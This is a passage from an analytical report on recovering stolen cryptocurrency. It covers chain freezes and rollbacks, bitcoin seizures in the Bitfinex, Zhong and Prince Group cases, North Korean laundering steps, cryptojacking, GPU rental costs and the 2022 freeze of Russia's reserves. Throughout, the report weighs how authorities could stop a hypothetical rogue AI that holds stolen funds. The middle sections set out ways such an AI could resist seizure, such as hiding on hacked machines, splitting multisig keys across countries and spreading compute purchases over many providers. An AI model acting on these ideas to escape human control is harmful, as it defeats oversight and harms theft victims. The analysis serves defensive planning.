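Suppose the thief swaps 100 of the stolen ether for Dana's bitcoin. Dana, who knows nothing about the theft, sells the ether to an exchange and withdraws the dollars to her bank. A rollback would return the 100 ether to Bybit but would not change the bitcoin ledger or the bank's. The thief would keep the bitcoin, Dana would keep the dollars, and the exchange would have paid for ether it no longer had. Ethereum was handling over a million transactions a day, so discarding even one day of blocks would have caused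 many such losses to people with no connection to Bybit.

Ethereum's operators could instead have tried to rewrite only the balances at the thieves' addresses, as they did in 2016. This would have spared innocent users if the operators had acted before the thieves sold anything. But the operators needed 33 days in 2016, and five days after the Bybit theft the FBI reported that the thieves had already converted some of the coins and spread them over thousands of addresses. Any list of addresses would have been out of date before most operators installed the software containing it.

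There was also less reason to try. The DAO had held 14% of all ether, so its failure threatened Ethereum itself. The ether taken from Bybit was about 0.3% of the total, and Bybit could cover the loss.

### Neutral ledgers and emergency powers

The April freeze on Arbitrum set off a wider argument, summarised in *Arbitrum Froze $70M of Stolen Funds. Was it Wrong?* (Capozzalo and Russo, 2026). Supporters said the council had targeted North Korean hackers and left other users alone. Haseeb Qureshi of the investment firm Dragonfly wrote that "decentralization is not a suicide pact". The council already had the power to move anyone's coins before the theft, and declining to use it against the thieves would not have removed it.

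Michael Egorov, founder of the trading service Curve, replied that a blockchain where a council can freeze anyone's funds is "not neutral infrastructure". Such a council could next target a dissident or anyone else a government names. Some supporters of the freeze were also uneasy. Robby Greenfield, commenting on the council's announcement, noted that its power to freeze funds is not limited to thieves' addresses.

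Egorov's worry is realistic because courts can pressure a council. Arbitrum publishes the names of its council members, and a judge can order them to act. North Korea's creditors went to court over the KelpDAO ether within weeks of the freeze. The council's power is also a target for hackers, since a thief who obtained nine of the 12 keys could take other people's coins the same way.

Russo proposes publishing the rules in advance, with objective conditions for a freeze, a vote within a fixed time, and automatic reversal of the freeze if the vote fails. Clear conditions would make abuse easier to spot. Automatic reversal looks riskier, because it could return the coins to the thief if too few people voted. Turnout for the Binance proposal exceeded the minimum by only about 7%.

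Arbitrum could also abolish its Security Council's emergency powers, but it relies on them for repairs. In May 2026 the council used them to fix a flaw in one of Arbitrum's governance contracts. Capozzalo and Russo suggest that some networks should keep such councils and others should do without, so that users can choose. But thieves will move stolen coins to a network without a council if they have time.

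### What makes intervention feasible

| Theft | Who had to agree | Time until the thief lost access | Amount blocked or reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The DAO, 2016 | Most miners and other operators | 33 days | All 3.6m ether, except on Ethereum Classic |
| BNB Chain, 2022 | About half of 26 validators | A few hours | About $460m of $570m |
| Cetus, 2025 | Validators with over a third of the stake | Same day | $162m of $223m |
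| KelpDAO, 2026 | 9 of 12 council members | Over two days | $71m of $292m |
| Binance, 2026 (Arbitrum only) | 9 of 12 council members | About four hours | $30m of $6.4bn |

A small group of validators can act quickly once someone alerts it, and those on BNB Chain and Sui stopped thieves who were already moving money out. Ethereum's operators were far slower in 2016 but still recovered everything on the main chain, because the thief could not move the stolen ether out and it had not mixed with anyone else's. A thief who plans ahead can avoid both a quick freeze and a later reversal by swapping the coins within minutes and moving them to a larger network.

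Bitcoin is the hardest case. The Binance thief's bitcoin sat at known addresses for about three weeks, unmixed, and no one blocked it. A few large mining pools, which combine many miners' computing power, produce most bitcoin blocks, so they could probably have frozen the coins by rejecting any block that moved them. But they would have had to agree to abandon bitcoin's main selling point for one company's benefit. In May 2019, Binance had considered asking miners to undo a theft of 7,000 bitcoin, but it dropped the idea within hours, partly because its chief executive feared damaging bitcoin's credibility.

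## Stolen bitcoin seized years later

US authorities have seized about 272,600 bitcoin in three cases, although no company could freeze the coins and no miners agreed to block them. At the 1 December 2026 price, those coins would be worth about $16.6 billion.

Nobody reversed a transfer in any of these cases, so the original thefts are still on the blockchain as valid payments. In two of the cases, police got the private keys and used them to sign a new transfer to a government-controlled address. A court order made the seizure lawful, but the bitcoin network needed only the signature to process the transfer.

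The police also have to move the coins quickly, because a key can have more than one copy. If they find a thief's key on a laptop and the thief's friend has a copy, whoever signs a transfer first gets the coins.

### Bitfinex: keys in a cloud account

In 2016 Ilya Lichtenstein hacked the exchange Bitfinex and sent 119,754 bitcoin to his own wallet in more than 2,000 transactions, according to the US Department of Justice. The coins were worth about $71 million at the time. He deleted log files that could have exposed him and waited nearly five months before moving any of the money, TRM Labs reports. His wife, Heather Morgan, helped him launder it. From 2019 the couple grew bolder, laundering tens of millions of dollars and trying to set up false identities and bank accounts in Ukraine and Russia, according to the law firm Davis+Gilbert (2024).

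Investigators could follow the coins on the blockchain, but they still had to identify the person behind them. Some of the stolen money had paid for a $500 Walmart gift card, which Morgan used for purchases delivered to her home, according to the prosecution's statement of facts, quoted by DSHR's Blog (2022).

In 2021 agents obtained a warrant for one of Lichtenstein's email accounts and received a copy of the encrypted files in the cloud storage linked to it. Around 31 January 2022 they decrypted several of the files, including a list of about 2,000 addresses with their private keys. The statement does not include their method. They may have found or guessed the password, so the encryption was not necessarily weak.

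According to ASIS International's *NYC Couple Pled Guilty to Conspiring*, the agents used the keys, with a court's approval, to take the 94,636 bitcoin left in the wallet, then worth $3.629 billion, and police arrested the couple in February 2022. A search of their flat turned up burner phones and SIM cards under the bed, but the keys came from the online account, according to OCCRP's *Confidential Report Flags Bitfinex Security Lapses in Huge 2016 Hack*.

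The government recovered 79% of the coins more than five years after the theft. It later ordered the return of over 94,000 bitcoin to Bitfinex, Bitcoin News reports. People could disagree about who deserved the coins, because Bitfinex had spread the loss across its customers in 2016 by cutting every balance by 36%. In exchange, it gave customers tokens that they could redeem for cash or convert into shares, and it redeemed all the tokens within eight months.

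A customer with 10 bitcoin would have lost 3.6 of them and received tokens for about $2,100. When agents seized the coins in 2022, 3.6 bitcoin were worth about $138,000. Bitfinex had repaid the loss in dollars, but the customer had missed the rise in price.

### James Zhong: keys in a popcorn tin

In September 2012 James Zhong took about 50,000 bitcoin from Silk Road, an illegal online market. He opened nine accounts and triggered more than 140 transactions in rapid succession, which tricked the site's withdrawal system into paying out far too much, according to SiliconANGLE's *Justice Department seizes $3.36B in bitcoin, convicts Silk Road thief* (2022).

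The police searched his house in Gainesville, Georgia, on 9 November 2021, just over nine years later. They seized 50,676 bitcoin, then worth over $3.36 billion, according to the IRS's *Historic $3.36 billion cryptocurrency seizure and conviction in connection with Silk Road* (2022). He kept the devices that gave access to the coins in an underground safe and a bathroom closet, where a small computer lay under blankets in a popcorn tin.

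It is less clear how the police found him. CryptoSlate's *Over 50K BTC from Silk Road worth officially seized by DOJ* quotes the US Attorney, Damian Williams, crediting cryptocurrency tracing and "good old-fashioned police work". A story from The Verge, copied by the website techyes (2022), says Zhong had "seemingly" alerted the authorities to his coins himself a few years earlier. If so, he might have kept the coins longer by not drawing attention to them.

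Zhong later cooperated and handed over more bitcoin, according to HotHardware's *US Feds Raid Silk Road Hacker's Home*. The government sought forfeiture of 51,680 bitcoin in all, about 1,000 more than it had seized in the search, according to No BS Bitcoin's *US Gov Announces Seizure of 50676.17 Bitcoin*. Zhong pleaded guilty to wire fraud in November 2022. Silk Road had shut down in 2013, leaving no lawful business to repay, so the government sought the coins for itself.

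### The Prince Group coins

In October 2025 US prosecutors filed for forfeiture of 127,271 bitcoin, then worth about $15 billion. They allege the coins came from crimes by Prince Group, a Cambodian conglomerate, and its chairman, Chen Zhi. According to the US Department of Justice's *Verified Complaint in Rem* (2025), the group ran at least ten compounds in Cambodia, where it forced trafficked workers to carry out online investment scams. Chen denies the charges.

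In December 2020 the coins were at 25 addresses. Prosecutors say Chen kept a record of these addresses and their seed phrases, the series of words that a wallet program can use to rebuild a private key.

The complaint describes how FBI analysts traced the coins to those addresses. One address carried the label "Lubian.com" on the blockchain. LuBian was once the sixth-largest bitcoin mining business in the world. Three other addresses had spent coins in the same transactions as the labelled one. Such a transaction needs a signature for each address, so the analysts concluded that all four had the same owner.

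Newly minted coins made up only 30% of what these four addresses received, when they normally make up more than 80% for a mining business. Prosecutors take this as a sign that Chen was mixing scam money with mined coins to hide its origin. They also have a chart they say he kept, which shows coins spreading across many addresses and coming back together in one.

The complaint says little about how the coins left Chen's addresses, only that someone "subsequently transferred" them all to other addresses and that the United States now has them.

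### The dispute over how the United States got them

Chen's lawyers asked the court on 10 March 2026 to dismiss the case and to make the government explain the seizure. MDF Law's *Prince Group and Chen Zhi’s $15 Billion Bitcoin Seizure Under Fire* summarises their version of events; the firm is seeking scam victims as clients. They say more than 127,000 bitcoin left the wallets within two hours in December 2020, in what looked like a theft. The owners sent over 1,400 messages on the blockchain asking for the coins back, but got no reply. The coins then sat largely untouched until mid-2024, when they moved to the addresses that the government now says it controls. A government notice dates the seizure to 23 July 2024.

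The theft theory depends on the wallets having weak keys. A bitcoin private key should be one of roughly 2²⁵⁶ possible numbers, far too many for anyone to try. But according to the motion, researchers found that the software behind these wallets may have derived its keys from a random starting number of only 32 bits, which has 2³², or about 4.3 billion, possible values. A computer that tested a million a second would try them all in about 72 minutes. According to The Rage, the tracing firm Arkham Intelligence concluded in 2025 that a thief had guessed LuBian's keys this way.

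Even if this theory is right, it explains only how somebody could have taken the coins, not who did. In November 2025 a Chinese state cybersecurity agency said the hack was probably a "state-level hacker operation" led by the United States. The US Justice Department says it took "legitimate law enforcement actions" against Chen, but prosecutors won't say how they got the bitcoin, according to Bloomberg Government's *US’s Mysterious $15 Billion Crypto Haul Faces Questions in Court* (2026).

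Independent experts haven't settled the matter either. Tom Robinson, a co-founder of Elliptic, thinks the United States may itself have hacked LuBian, or LuBian may have faked the hack to launder the money, according to Blockworks' *Capitol Gains*. Another suggestion is that a well-meaning hacker took the coins and gave them to the government. Ari Redbord of TRM Labs told Bloomberg that it could have been a hack, an internal theft or a government operation.

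Chen's seed phrases could have moved the coins in December 2020, but not in 2024, because by then they were at other addresses with different keys. So the government either already controlled those addresses or got the coins from whoever did. If it took the coins in 2020, it held them for almost five years before telling anyone. If it first got them in 2024, someone else had kept them for three and a half years.

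The United States did not need to arrest Chen to seize the bitcoin. He was still at large when prosecutors announced the case, according to the US Department of Justice's *Chairman of Prince Group Indicted for Operating Cambodian Forced Labor Scam Compounds*. Cambodia sent him to China in January 2026.

By late March 2026, dozens of parties, including Chen, had claimed the money, but nobody had received any of it. Some claimants were victims of terrorist attacks who hold court judgments against Iran and say that LuBian mined the coins there. Prosecutors replied that the coins had only "the most tenuous of connections" to any Iranian entity, but a judge let 9/11 claimants pursue the coins, according to Law360's *United States of America v. Approximately 127,271 bitcoin* (2025). The government argues it is entitled to keep them. By 1 December 2026, falling prices had cut their value to about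 $7.7 billion, roughly half what it was when the case began.

### Which methods work without a person to arrest

The three cases involve at least four ways of getting a key. There would be a fifth if China's accusation is true and the hackers broke into LuBian's computers instead of guessing its keys. The table covers whether each way would work against keys that exist only on computers, with no human holder.

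| Method | Case | What the police need | Keys held only on computers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search a building | Zhong | The address and a warrant | Works if the police can find the machine |
| Get files from a cloud company | Bitfinex | The account, a warrant and a way to decrypt the files | Works if the company obeys the court |
| Persuade the holder to cooperate | Zhong's extra coins | Someone who fears prison | Fails |
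| Guess weak keys | LuBian, in theory | Knowledge of the flaw | Works only if the keys are weak |
| Hack the machine | LuBian, in one version of China's accusation | A way in | Works if the machine is reachable |

Investigators need a person only if they are relying on persuasion to get the keys. They can also search for the keys, whether in a house or a data centre. The Bitfinex warrant is the closest precedent for a rogue AI, because the agents took the keys from a company's servers before they arrested anyone.

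Finding the right server could be harder. Morgan's deliveries led agents to her home, but a rogue AI has no home and needs no deliveries. It would still have to run somewhere, and if it rented computers, the company that owned them would have records of the account and the payments. An AI that hid on hacked machines would leave fewer records, but the owners could discover it and wipe the machines or hand them to the police.

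Encryption also protects software less well than it protects a person. A human thief can memorise a password and refuse to reveal it. A program that makes payments without human help must unlock its own keys, so whatever unlocks them must also be on a computer somewhere. If the police copy that computer's storage and memory while it is running, they may get both the keys and the means to unlock them.

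A careful AI could make seizure harder by using a wallet that needs several keys for each payment, as Cetus did with the money recovered on Sui. If it kept the keys with different hosting companies in different countries, a warrant in one country might produce only one key, which couldn't move the money by itself. But the AI would still need a program to collect enough signatures to spend the money, and someone who took control of that program could spend it too.

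Guessing keys would probably fail against a capable AI, because standard wallet software already generates keys that nobody can find by trial and error. LuBian could have avoided its alleged mistake in 2020.

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly announced that they had separately found, while testing unreleased models, mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not name the algorithms, so the announcement is not evidence for or against a weakness in bitcoin keys.

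These three cases also can't show how often police succeed, because seizures make the news and thieves who keep their keys hidden don't. Victims of most of the largest cryptocurrency thefts have recovered very little. Still, a holding can look secure for years and then disappear in one transaction, as Zhong's did after nine years, when police found his keys in a popcorn tin.

Police might not need to read the key to stop a rogue AI from spending stolen bitcoin. If they found and wiped every computer that held a copy of the key, the coins would stay at the same address forever, and the victim would recover nothing.

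## What stolen money buys before it can be stopped

James Zhong still had nearly all of his stolen bitcoin when the police found the popcorn tin. If he had spent it, they would have had to look for whatever he had bought. A thief can try to beat a freeze or a search by spending quickly, but it takes time to turn the money into something a seller accepts, pay, and wait for delivery. Some purchases are also much easier to take back than others.

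### Three kinds of purchase

Suppose a thief steals $3 million and spends it within a week. The thief rents computers with the first million, buys copper with the second and buys a warehouse with the third. The victim traces all three payments two months later.

By then the rented computers have finished running, and no court can order the return of computing time, labour or bribes. The thief has sold the copper to a cable factory that knew nothing of the theft, so the victim would have to find the money from that sale. A court can order the forfeiture of the warehouse, because it is still standing and the land register lists an owner. If the thief had bought computer chips instead of renting computers, a court could order their forfeiture too, but the police would first have to find them.

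The safest purchases are therefore things the thief uses up at once, such as rented computer time or hired work. These can't be resold, so the thief gains only from what the computers calculated or the workers made. Andariel, a North Korean hacking group, locks companies' files and demands payment to unlock them. It spends the proceeds on running costs such as rented servers, according to *The DPRK's Violation and Evasion of UN Sanctions* (2025), a report by the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team, which eleven countries set up to monitor North Korea. If police later traced the payments, Andariel would already have used the servers for its next attack.

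A bribe works similarly, although the payment can leave evidence. Forkast, a news site, reports that alleged Chinese spies paid an agent about $41,000 in bitcoin and later another $20,000. The tracing firm Elliptic followed all the bribes back to Wasabi, the coinjoin program. Nobody has said that this bitcoin was stolen, but if stolen coins were used to bribe an official, tracing them could help convict the official but could not undo the favour.

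Goods for resale can bring in more than they cost. Prosecutors in a case against a North Korean banker, Sim Hyon Sop, and several Chinese facilitators allege that US banks unknowingly processed at least 310 payments, totaling about $74 million, for leaf tobacco. State-owned factories in North Korea made the tobacco into cigarettes. The US Department of Justice's *United States v. Sim Hyon-Sop, et al* estimates the revenue at up to $700 million, more than nine times the payments. Part of that must have covered manufacturing and other costs, and the department does not say that stolen cryptocurrency paid for this tobacco.

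Durable property is the easiest kind to seize if it is in a country whose courts will help. North Korea rewards its hackers for major thefts with cash and apartments, according to Cyprus Mail's *Binance heist exposes North Korea's elite hacker army* (2026). American courts could not seize any of those apartments that are in Pyongyang.

### How North Korea turns coins into bank deposits

North Korea has stolen $12.8 billion in cryptocurrency since 2017, according to TRM Labs' *North Korea Has Stolen USD 12.8 Billion in Crypto*. Few sellers of machinery or fuel accept stolen ether, so most of it has to become ordinary money first. The Monitoring Team describes nine steps that the hackers usually follow, though they sometimes skip one:

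1. Swap the stolen tokens, mainly for ether, bitcoin or DAI, a stablecoin that no company issues.
2. Put some of the coins through a mixer.
3. Exchange ether for bitcoin.
4. Store the bitcoin in private wallets.
5. Mix it again.
6. Exchange it for TRX, the native coin of the Tron blockchain.
7. Swap the TRX for USDT.
8. Send the USDT to a private broker, usually in China.
9. Receive ordinary money from the broker, often in bank accounts linked to Chinese payment cards.

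The storage step can last for years. The last three steps are riskier for the hackers, because Tether or a bank can then block the money. The hackers or their helpers control the bank accounts, which are often in the names of Chinese citizens. At least 15 Chinese banks have held accounts that North Koreans used to launder money.

China could therefore stop some of this money after it has left the blockchain. Countries in the Monitoring Team say that since 2023 they have given China brokers' names, passport details and bank account numbers. China did not indicate that it had acted on any of this information.

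The Bybit theft gives some idea of how long cashing out takes. By April 2025, two months after the theft, a broker in Hong Kong had helped the hackers cash out more than $100 million, about 7% of the total. A broker in Russia cashed out at least $60 million in stolen cryptocurrency, some of it from Bybit. By September, seven months after the theft, the Monitoring Team thought the hackers had "likely" cashed out all of it. Bybit and other companies recovered or froze about 5%, so the hackers cannot have cashed out everything, but they may have cashed out the rest.

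Another account suggests that North Korea gets paid sooner. Greig reports that, according to Michael Barnhart, a researcher at the security firm DTEX, TraderTraitor usually sells its stolen coins to Chinese launderers immediately, for a lump sum or a percentage. A launderer who pays a lump sum takes on the risk of a later freeze, so will want a larger discount. North Korea could then spend the lump sum months before the launderer finishes. The Monitoring Team also thinks the hackers handed some of the Bybit laundering to Chinese intermediaries, but it gives no figure for their cut.

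Thieves who don't plan how to move the money out can lose all of it. In March 2024 a North Korean who had been hired as a developer took about 17,400 ether, worth $62.5 million, from Munchables, a game on a small blockchain called Blast. Blast's own bridge to Ethereum required a 14-day wait, and other bridges would carry at most 3 ether at a time, so moving the whole sum through them would have taken about 5,800 transfers. The thief cashed out only $6,220 and returned the stolen ether the next day, after talks with Blast's founder.

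### From bank deposits to goods

The most complete public account of stolen cryptocurrency being used to buy goods for North Korea comes from another indictment of Sim, who represented the country's Foreign Trade Bank, unsealed in April 2023. The US Department of Justice's *North Korean Foreign Trade Bank Representative Charged in Crypto Laundering Conspiracies* describes the alleged scheme. Hackers robbed cryptocurrency exchanges and sent part of the proceeds to a single bitcoin address. Sim arranged payments through a person known only by the online name "Jammy Chen", who recruited two traders, Wu Huihui and Cheng Hung Man. The traders found front companies in Hong Kong, which bought the goods and paid for them in US dollars.

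*U.S. Indicts Four Men in Scheme to Launder Cryptocurrency for North Korea*, a news report, says the goods were bought in 2018 and included tobacco and communications equipment. North Korea's hackers had begun stealing cryptocurrency in 2017, so the money took less than two years to reach the sellers. The Justice Department's announcement did not give a price for the goods. The Monitoring Team adds that Wu helped a hacker sell over $2.6 million in bitcoin, and that in 2019 he converted millions of dollars' worth of cryptocurrency into Chinese yuan and paid it into accounts North Korea controlled.

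More recently, North Korean officials have tried to skip the conversion into ordinary money and trade directly in USDT. The Monitoring Team lists five such deals.

| Date | Deal | Amount | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Buy fuel from Russia | not given | Attempted |
| 2025 | Buy an armoured vehicle | nearly $1m | Intended |
| 2024 | Sell several tons of gold | about $300m | Sought a buyer |
| Late 2024 | Sell portable anti-aircraft missiles to a buyer in Sudan | over $10m | Had a contract |
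| January 2025 | Sell military radios and radar to a customer in Laos | not given | Sold, partly for USDT |

Only the first two are purchases, and there is no confirmation that North Korea completed either. In the other three, North Korea would receive USDT. The Monitoring Team also does not say that the USDT for the fuel or the vehicle came from hacking. The list is therefore better evidence that North Korea likes to trade in USDT than that it has bought vehicles or fuel with stolen coins.

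### How much of the weapons programme theft pays for

The evidence gets weaker as the money gets closer to a purchase. Anyone can check on a public blockchain that coins left Bybit and reached particular addresses. The link from those addresses to named brokers depends on information from governments and companies, some of which includes bank details that others could check. The link to tobacco and communications equipment comes from an indictment whose allegations prosecutors have yet to prove in court. None of these sources shows stolen coins being used to pay for a missile.

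The claims that stolen money funds weapons are official estimates. The Wilson Center reports that in 2024 a senior US official said about half of North Korea's foreign-currency earnings came from cybercrime, and a UN report repeated member states' claims that hacking largely funds the weapons programme. After the Binance theft, an FBI official said that North Korea "relies on proceeds from large-scale cryptocurrency theft" to fund its weapons.

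The figure of one half looks too high once North Korea's income from Russia is included. *North Korea has every incentive to keep stealing crypto, analysts say* (Lee, 2026) cites an estimate that North Korea has earned $22 billion since 2022 by supporting Russia's war in Ukraine, or roughly $4.5 billion a year. For 2024, the Monitoring Team puts cryptocurrency theft at $1.19 billion or more, and the earnings of North Koreans who work remotely for foreign companies, often under false names, at $350 million to $800 million. Even if both count as cybercrime and brokers took nothing, they would make up between a quarter and a third of the combined income from theft, remote work and Russia.

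That comparison is rough because the Russian income probably varied a lot from year to year, and Russia may have paid partly in oil or weapons technology, which would not count as foreign currency. Theft may also make up a much larger share in 2026, since TRM Labs attributes $7.4 billion of that year's thefts to North Korea. However, companies froze almost half of the money from the largest theft.

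A precise share might not mean much anyway, because money from different sources is interchangeable. If stolen bitcoin pays for tobacco, the government can spend its earnings from Russia on missiles instead. According to the Monitoring Team, the agencies that employ the remote workers spend their earnings on weapons and on consumer goods and construction at home.

### Charles Parks and $3.5 million of unpaid computing

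A thief can also steal computing directly instead of stealing money to buy it. The US Department of Justice's *Crypto Influencer Sentenced to Prison for Multi-Million Dollar “Cryptojacking” Scheme* explains how Charles Parks of Omaha, Nebraska, used more than $3.5 million worth of cloud computing from two large companies between January and August 2021 without paying for it.

Parks opened many accounts under different names, using email addresses from companies he had set up, including MultiMillionaire LLC. He told one provider that he was building an online training company for 10,000 students at a time, and the providers raised the limits on how much computing he could use. When they asked about odd usage and unpaid bills, he put them off. He used the computers to mine ether and other coins, which blockchains paid him for doing calculations.

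Parks took $3.5 million worth of computing and earned just under $1 million by mining with it, or less than 29 cents on the dollar. Someone who needed the computing itself, perhaps to train an AI model, would have got the full $3.5 million worth.

He converted the coins into dollars through exchanges, an online payment company and a marketplace for digital collectibles. Then he bought first-class hotel rooms, travel, jewellery and a Mercedes. The US Department of Justice's *Nebraska Man Indicted for Multi-Million Dollar "Cryptojacking" Scheme* announced that he had been arrested on 13 April 2024, more than two and a half years after the scheme ended. The hotel stays and travel were long over by then, but the car was still available, and in August 2025 a judge ordered him to forfeit it along with $500,000. He received a prison sentence of a year and a day.

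The two cloud companies bore the loss. Their costs were probably below $3.5 million, because that figure is based on the prices they charge, but they had paid for electricity and tied up machines that other customers could have rented. When the judge sentenced Parks, he had not yet decided how much Parks owed them. Even if they receive every dollar Parks mined, they will be about $2.5 million short of the $3.5 million.

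A cloud company that bills customers at the end of the month is in effect giving them computing on credit. If a customer doesn't pay, the company can close the account, but it can't take back the computing already used. Parks ran up unpaid bills for about eight months, averaging around $14,000 a day, which may have been small enough for the providers to treat as a billing problem.

### How fast a thief can spend money on computing

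A thief with stolen money doesn't need credit, but can spend only as fast as sellers can supply computing. If one processor costs p dollars an hour, spending S dollars within T hours takes S/(pT) processors running continuously. At $2.50 an hour, spending $10 million in 72 hours takes about 55,600 processors.

The H100, an Nvidia chip that companies use to train and run AI models, rents for $2 to $12 an hour, with a median of about $3.39, according to *H100 Rental Price in September 2026* (Narahari, 2026), a guide on a chip-rental company's website. *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (IntuitionLabs, 2025, updated October 2026) lists Amazon's price as $5.97 for capacity reserved and paid for in advance. Google charged about $11.06 in July, according to *Data Center GPU Pricing 2026* (IntuitionLabs, 2026). *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* (Sarı), which tracks 75 providers, gives median prices in November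 of $5.45 for the newest chips and $1.60 for those from 2020 to 2023, a group that includes the H100 and some cheaper models.

| Price per processor-hour | Based on | Processors needed to spend $10m in 72 hours |
|---|---|---|
| $1.60 | Chips from 2020 to 2023, median | 86,800 |
| $3.39 | H100, median | 41,000 |
| $5.45 | Newest chips, median | 25,500 |
| $5.97 | H100, Amazon, paid in advance | 23,300 |
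| $11.06 | H100, Google | 12,600 |

A thief who pays a higher price can spend the money faster but gets less computing. $10 million buys less than a third as much H100 time at Google's price as at the median price.

Amazon advertises clusters of up to 20,000 of these chips, according to IntuitionLabs. Renting the largest for 72 hours at $5.97 per chip per hour would cost about $8.6 million, which is less than the $10 million. An unknown customer is very unlikely to get a cluster that size immediately, since even Parks had to persuade his providers to raise his limits. He spent about $600 an hour on average, while spending $10 million in 72 hours would require about $139,000 an hour, over 200 times as much.

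The thief could split the order to attract less attention. Spread evenly over the 75 providers in Sarı's index, 41,000 processors would come to about 550 each. But the thief would then need to pass identity checks and open an account with every provider. False papers are available; the Monitoring Team reports that two employees of a Chinese company helped North Korean hackers obtain fraudulent identity documents. Still, each new account gives another provider a chance to ask questions, and many of the smaller providers may not have 550 processors free.

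Chips were already scarce in 2026. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* describes a "run on GPUs" (the type of processor used for AI) at large and small cloud companies, with rental prices for Nvidia's H100 up 40%. Tunguz, an investor, reports that the price of Nvidia's newer B200 chip rose from $2.31 to $4.95 an hour in six weeks that spring. A thief trying to rent tens of thousands of chips at once would push prices up further, so the formula's assumption of a fixed price doesn't hold for an order this large.

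A thief who pays for computing in advance spends the money sooner but doesn't get the computing any sooner. Suppose a thief spends $10 million in advance on time on 1,000 H100 processors at Amazon's price. Using all of that time would take about 70 days. If the victim traces the payment after three days, the thief has used only about $430,000 of computing, or 4%. The provider can then close the account, and if it does, the thief loses the other 96% whether or not the provider has to return that money to the victim.

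Stolen money is also hard to spend quickly on labour. North Korea's remote workers abroad earn about $10,000 a month on average, according to the Monitoring Team. At that rate, a thief would have to employ 10,000 people to spend $10 million on wages in three days, and hiring that many would take far longer. The thief could instead pay fewer people months in advance, but they could then keep the money without doing the work.

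The largest thefts yield far more money than a thief could spend on computing before anyone reacts. Even a thief who managed to rent Amazon's largest cluster, at $5.97 per processor-hour, would need almost a year to spend $1 billion, while Tether made its first freeze less than an hour after the Binance theft.

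## The 2022 freeze of Russia's central bank reserves

In February 2022 Russia's central bank had about $630 billion in reserves. Within four days of the invasion of Ukraine, governments had cut it off from about $300 billion of that, and almost five years later it still can't use the money. No other freeze comes close in size. Russia had not stolen these reserves, but the case is relevant to a rogue AI because anyone with more money than they can spend quickly has to keep the rest somewhere, and freezing an AI's money would need similar cooperation between governments.

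### Why the money was within reach

A central bank keeps foreign reserves to pay for imports or defend its currency in a crisis. If the rouble falls, the Bank of Russia can buy roubles with euros, which pushes the rouble back up. To do this, it needs assets it can sell quickly in large amounts. Apart from gold, these are mostly deposits and government bonds in a few major currencies.

Russia could store gold at home, but a euro bond exists only as an entry in a ledger. *Central Securities Depositories and Geopolitical Risks* (Havrylchyk, 2025) explains that the issuer registers the bond with a central securities depository, which keeps the final record of who owns it. J.P. Morgan founded Euroclear, one of the largest depositories, in Brussels in 1968 and chose Belgium partly because its government was politically neutral. The Bank of Russia could sell a bond it held at Euroclear only if Euroclear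 recorded the sale.

The table applies the 1 January 2022 shares from Bloomberg's *Russia Added Yuan, Euro to Reserves Before War, Cut Dollar Share* to a total of $630 billion.

| Asset | Share | Approximate value | After the freeze |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euros | 33.9% | $214bn | Blocked |
| Gold | 21.5% | $135bn | Available, in Russia |
| Yuan | 17.1% | $108bn | Available |
| Dollars | 10.9% | $69bn | Blocked |
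| Other | 16.6% | $105bn | Partly blocked, including pounds and yen |

The euros and dollars alone come to about $282 billion. Some early claims were much higher. The Financial Times' *The New Era of Financial Warfare* (2022) cites an estimate that the sanctions had neutralised two thirds of the reserves, or more than $420 billion. That can't be right, because Russia held only about $387 billion in reserves other than gold and yuan.

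Russia had prepared for American sanctions. After annexing Crimea in 2014, it moved much of its money out of the United States but kept it in dollars elsewhere, according to the White House's *Background Press Call by Senior Administration Officials* (2022). During 2021 it halved the share of its reserves held in dollars and bought more euros, which would have helped if the United States had acted alone. But the other countries that issue liquid reserve currencies also blocked Russia's reserves. The governor of the Bank of Russia later said that the "list of the countries issuing liquid reserve currencies is limited", as quoted in Bloomberg Línea's *Russia Has Found No Place Yet to Invest Reserves After Sanctions* (2022).

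### Four days in February

Russia invaded Ukraine on Thursday 24 February. Within hours, Canada's finance minister, Chrystia Freeland, sent Washington a written plan to punish the Russian central bank, the Financial Times reports. That night Italy's prime minister, Mario Draghi, told other EU leaders that Russia could use its reserves to soften the effect of every other sanction.

On Friday the European Central Bank confirmed that some eurozone central banks held Russian reserves, according to Central Banking's *Some Eurosystem central banks hold Bank of Russia assets, ECB says*. The US Treasury secretary, Janet Yellen, feared that a freeze would push other countries away from the dollar. CNAS's *How America Wasted Its Most Powerful Economic Weapon* (2025) says she agreed to it after a phone call from Draghi, whom she knew from his years as head of the European Central Bank.

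The allies announced the plan on Saturday evening, before they had decided how to carry it out. According to the White House's *Background Press Call by a Senior Administration Official* (2022), they were "still finalizing the specific execution modality".

The Bank of Russia therefore had more than a day's warning, and it tried to bring money home or move it somewhere safer, but the markets were closed. Governments used the weekend to prepare their measures, whereas in the Bangladesh Bank theft the hackers had used a weekend to gain time. The EU acted on Sunday night, and British officials worked to finish their measures before London markets opened at 7 a.m. on Monday. At 7:04 a.m. on Monday in Washington, before American markets opened, US officials told reporters that their ban would take effect immediately. If Russia had held its reserves in bitcoin or stablecoins, it could have moved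 them on Saturday night.

By Monday morning the rouble had lost about 30% of its value and the Bank of Russia had raised its interest rate from 9.5% to 20%.

The officials said the freeze followed "months" of planning. CNAS says neither the US nor Europe had thoroughly vetted the idea, and the Financial Times reports that pre-war planning had focused on cutting Russian banks off from SWIFT. These accounts are compatible if governments spent those months mainly building contacts with each other. American officials had spent 10 to 15 hours a week on secure calls with the EU and its members since November.

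### The legal powers, and what Russia kept

The United States issued a new directive under Executive Order 14024, an existing order on Russia. The directive barred Americans and American companies from any transaction with Russia's central bank, finance ministry or National Wealth Fund, according to the US Treasury's *Treasury Prohibits Transactions with Central Bank of Russia* (2022). In the EU, *Council Regulation (EU) 2022/334* (2022) banned transactions related to managing the central bank's reserves and assets, though national authorities could make exceptions to protect financial stability.

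Both bans worked through the institutions that held the money. If the Bank of Russia told Euroclear to sell a bond, Euroclear had to refuse. Enforcing the bans didn't require a password, a private key or Russia's cooperation.

Russia kept its gold and yuan, and it kept most of its income because the US Treasury exempted certain energy payments and Europe went on buying Russian oil and gas. Russia's current-account surplus, roughly what it earned abroad minus what it spent there, was more than $200 billion in 2022, over two thirds of the sum it had lost access to. The rouble recovered much of its early loss within five weeks, helped by limits on moving money out of the country.

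### Who owns the frozen money

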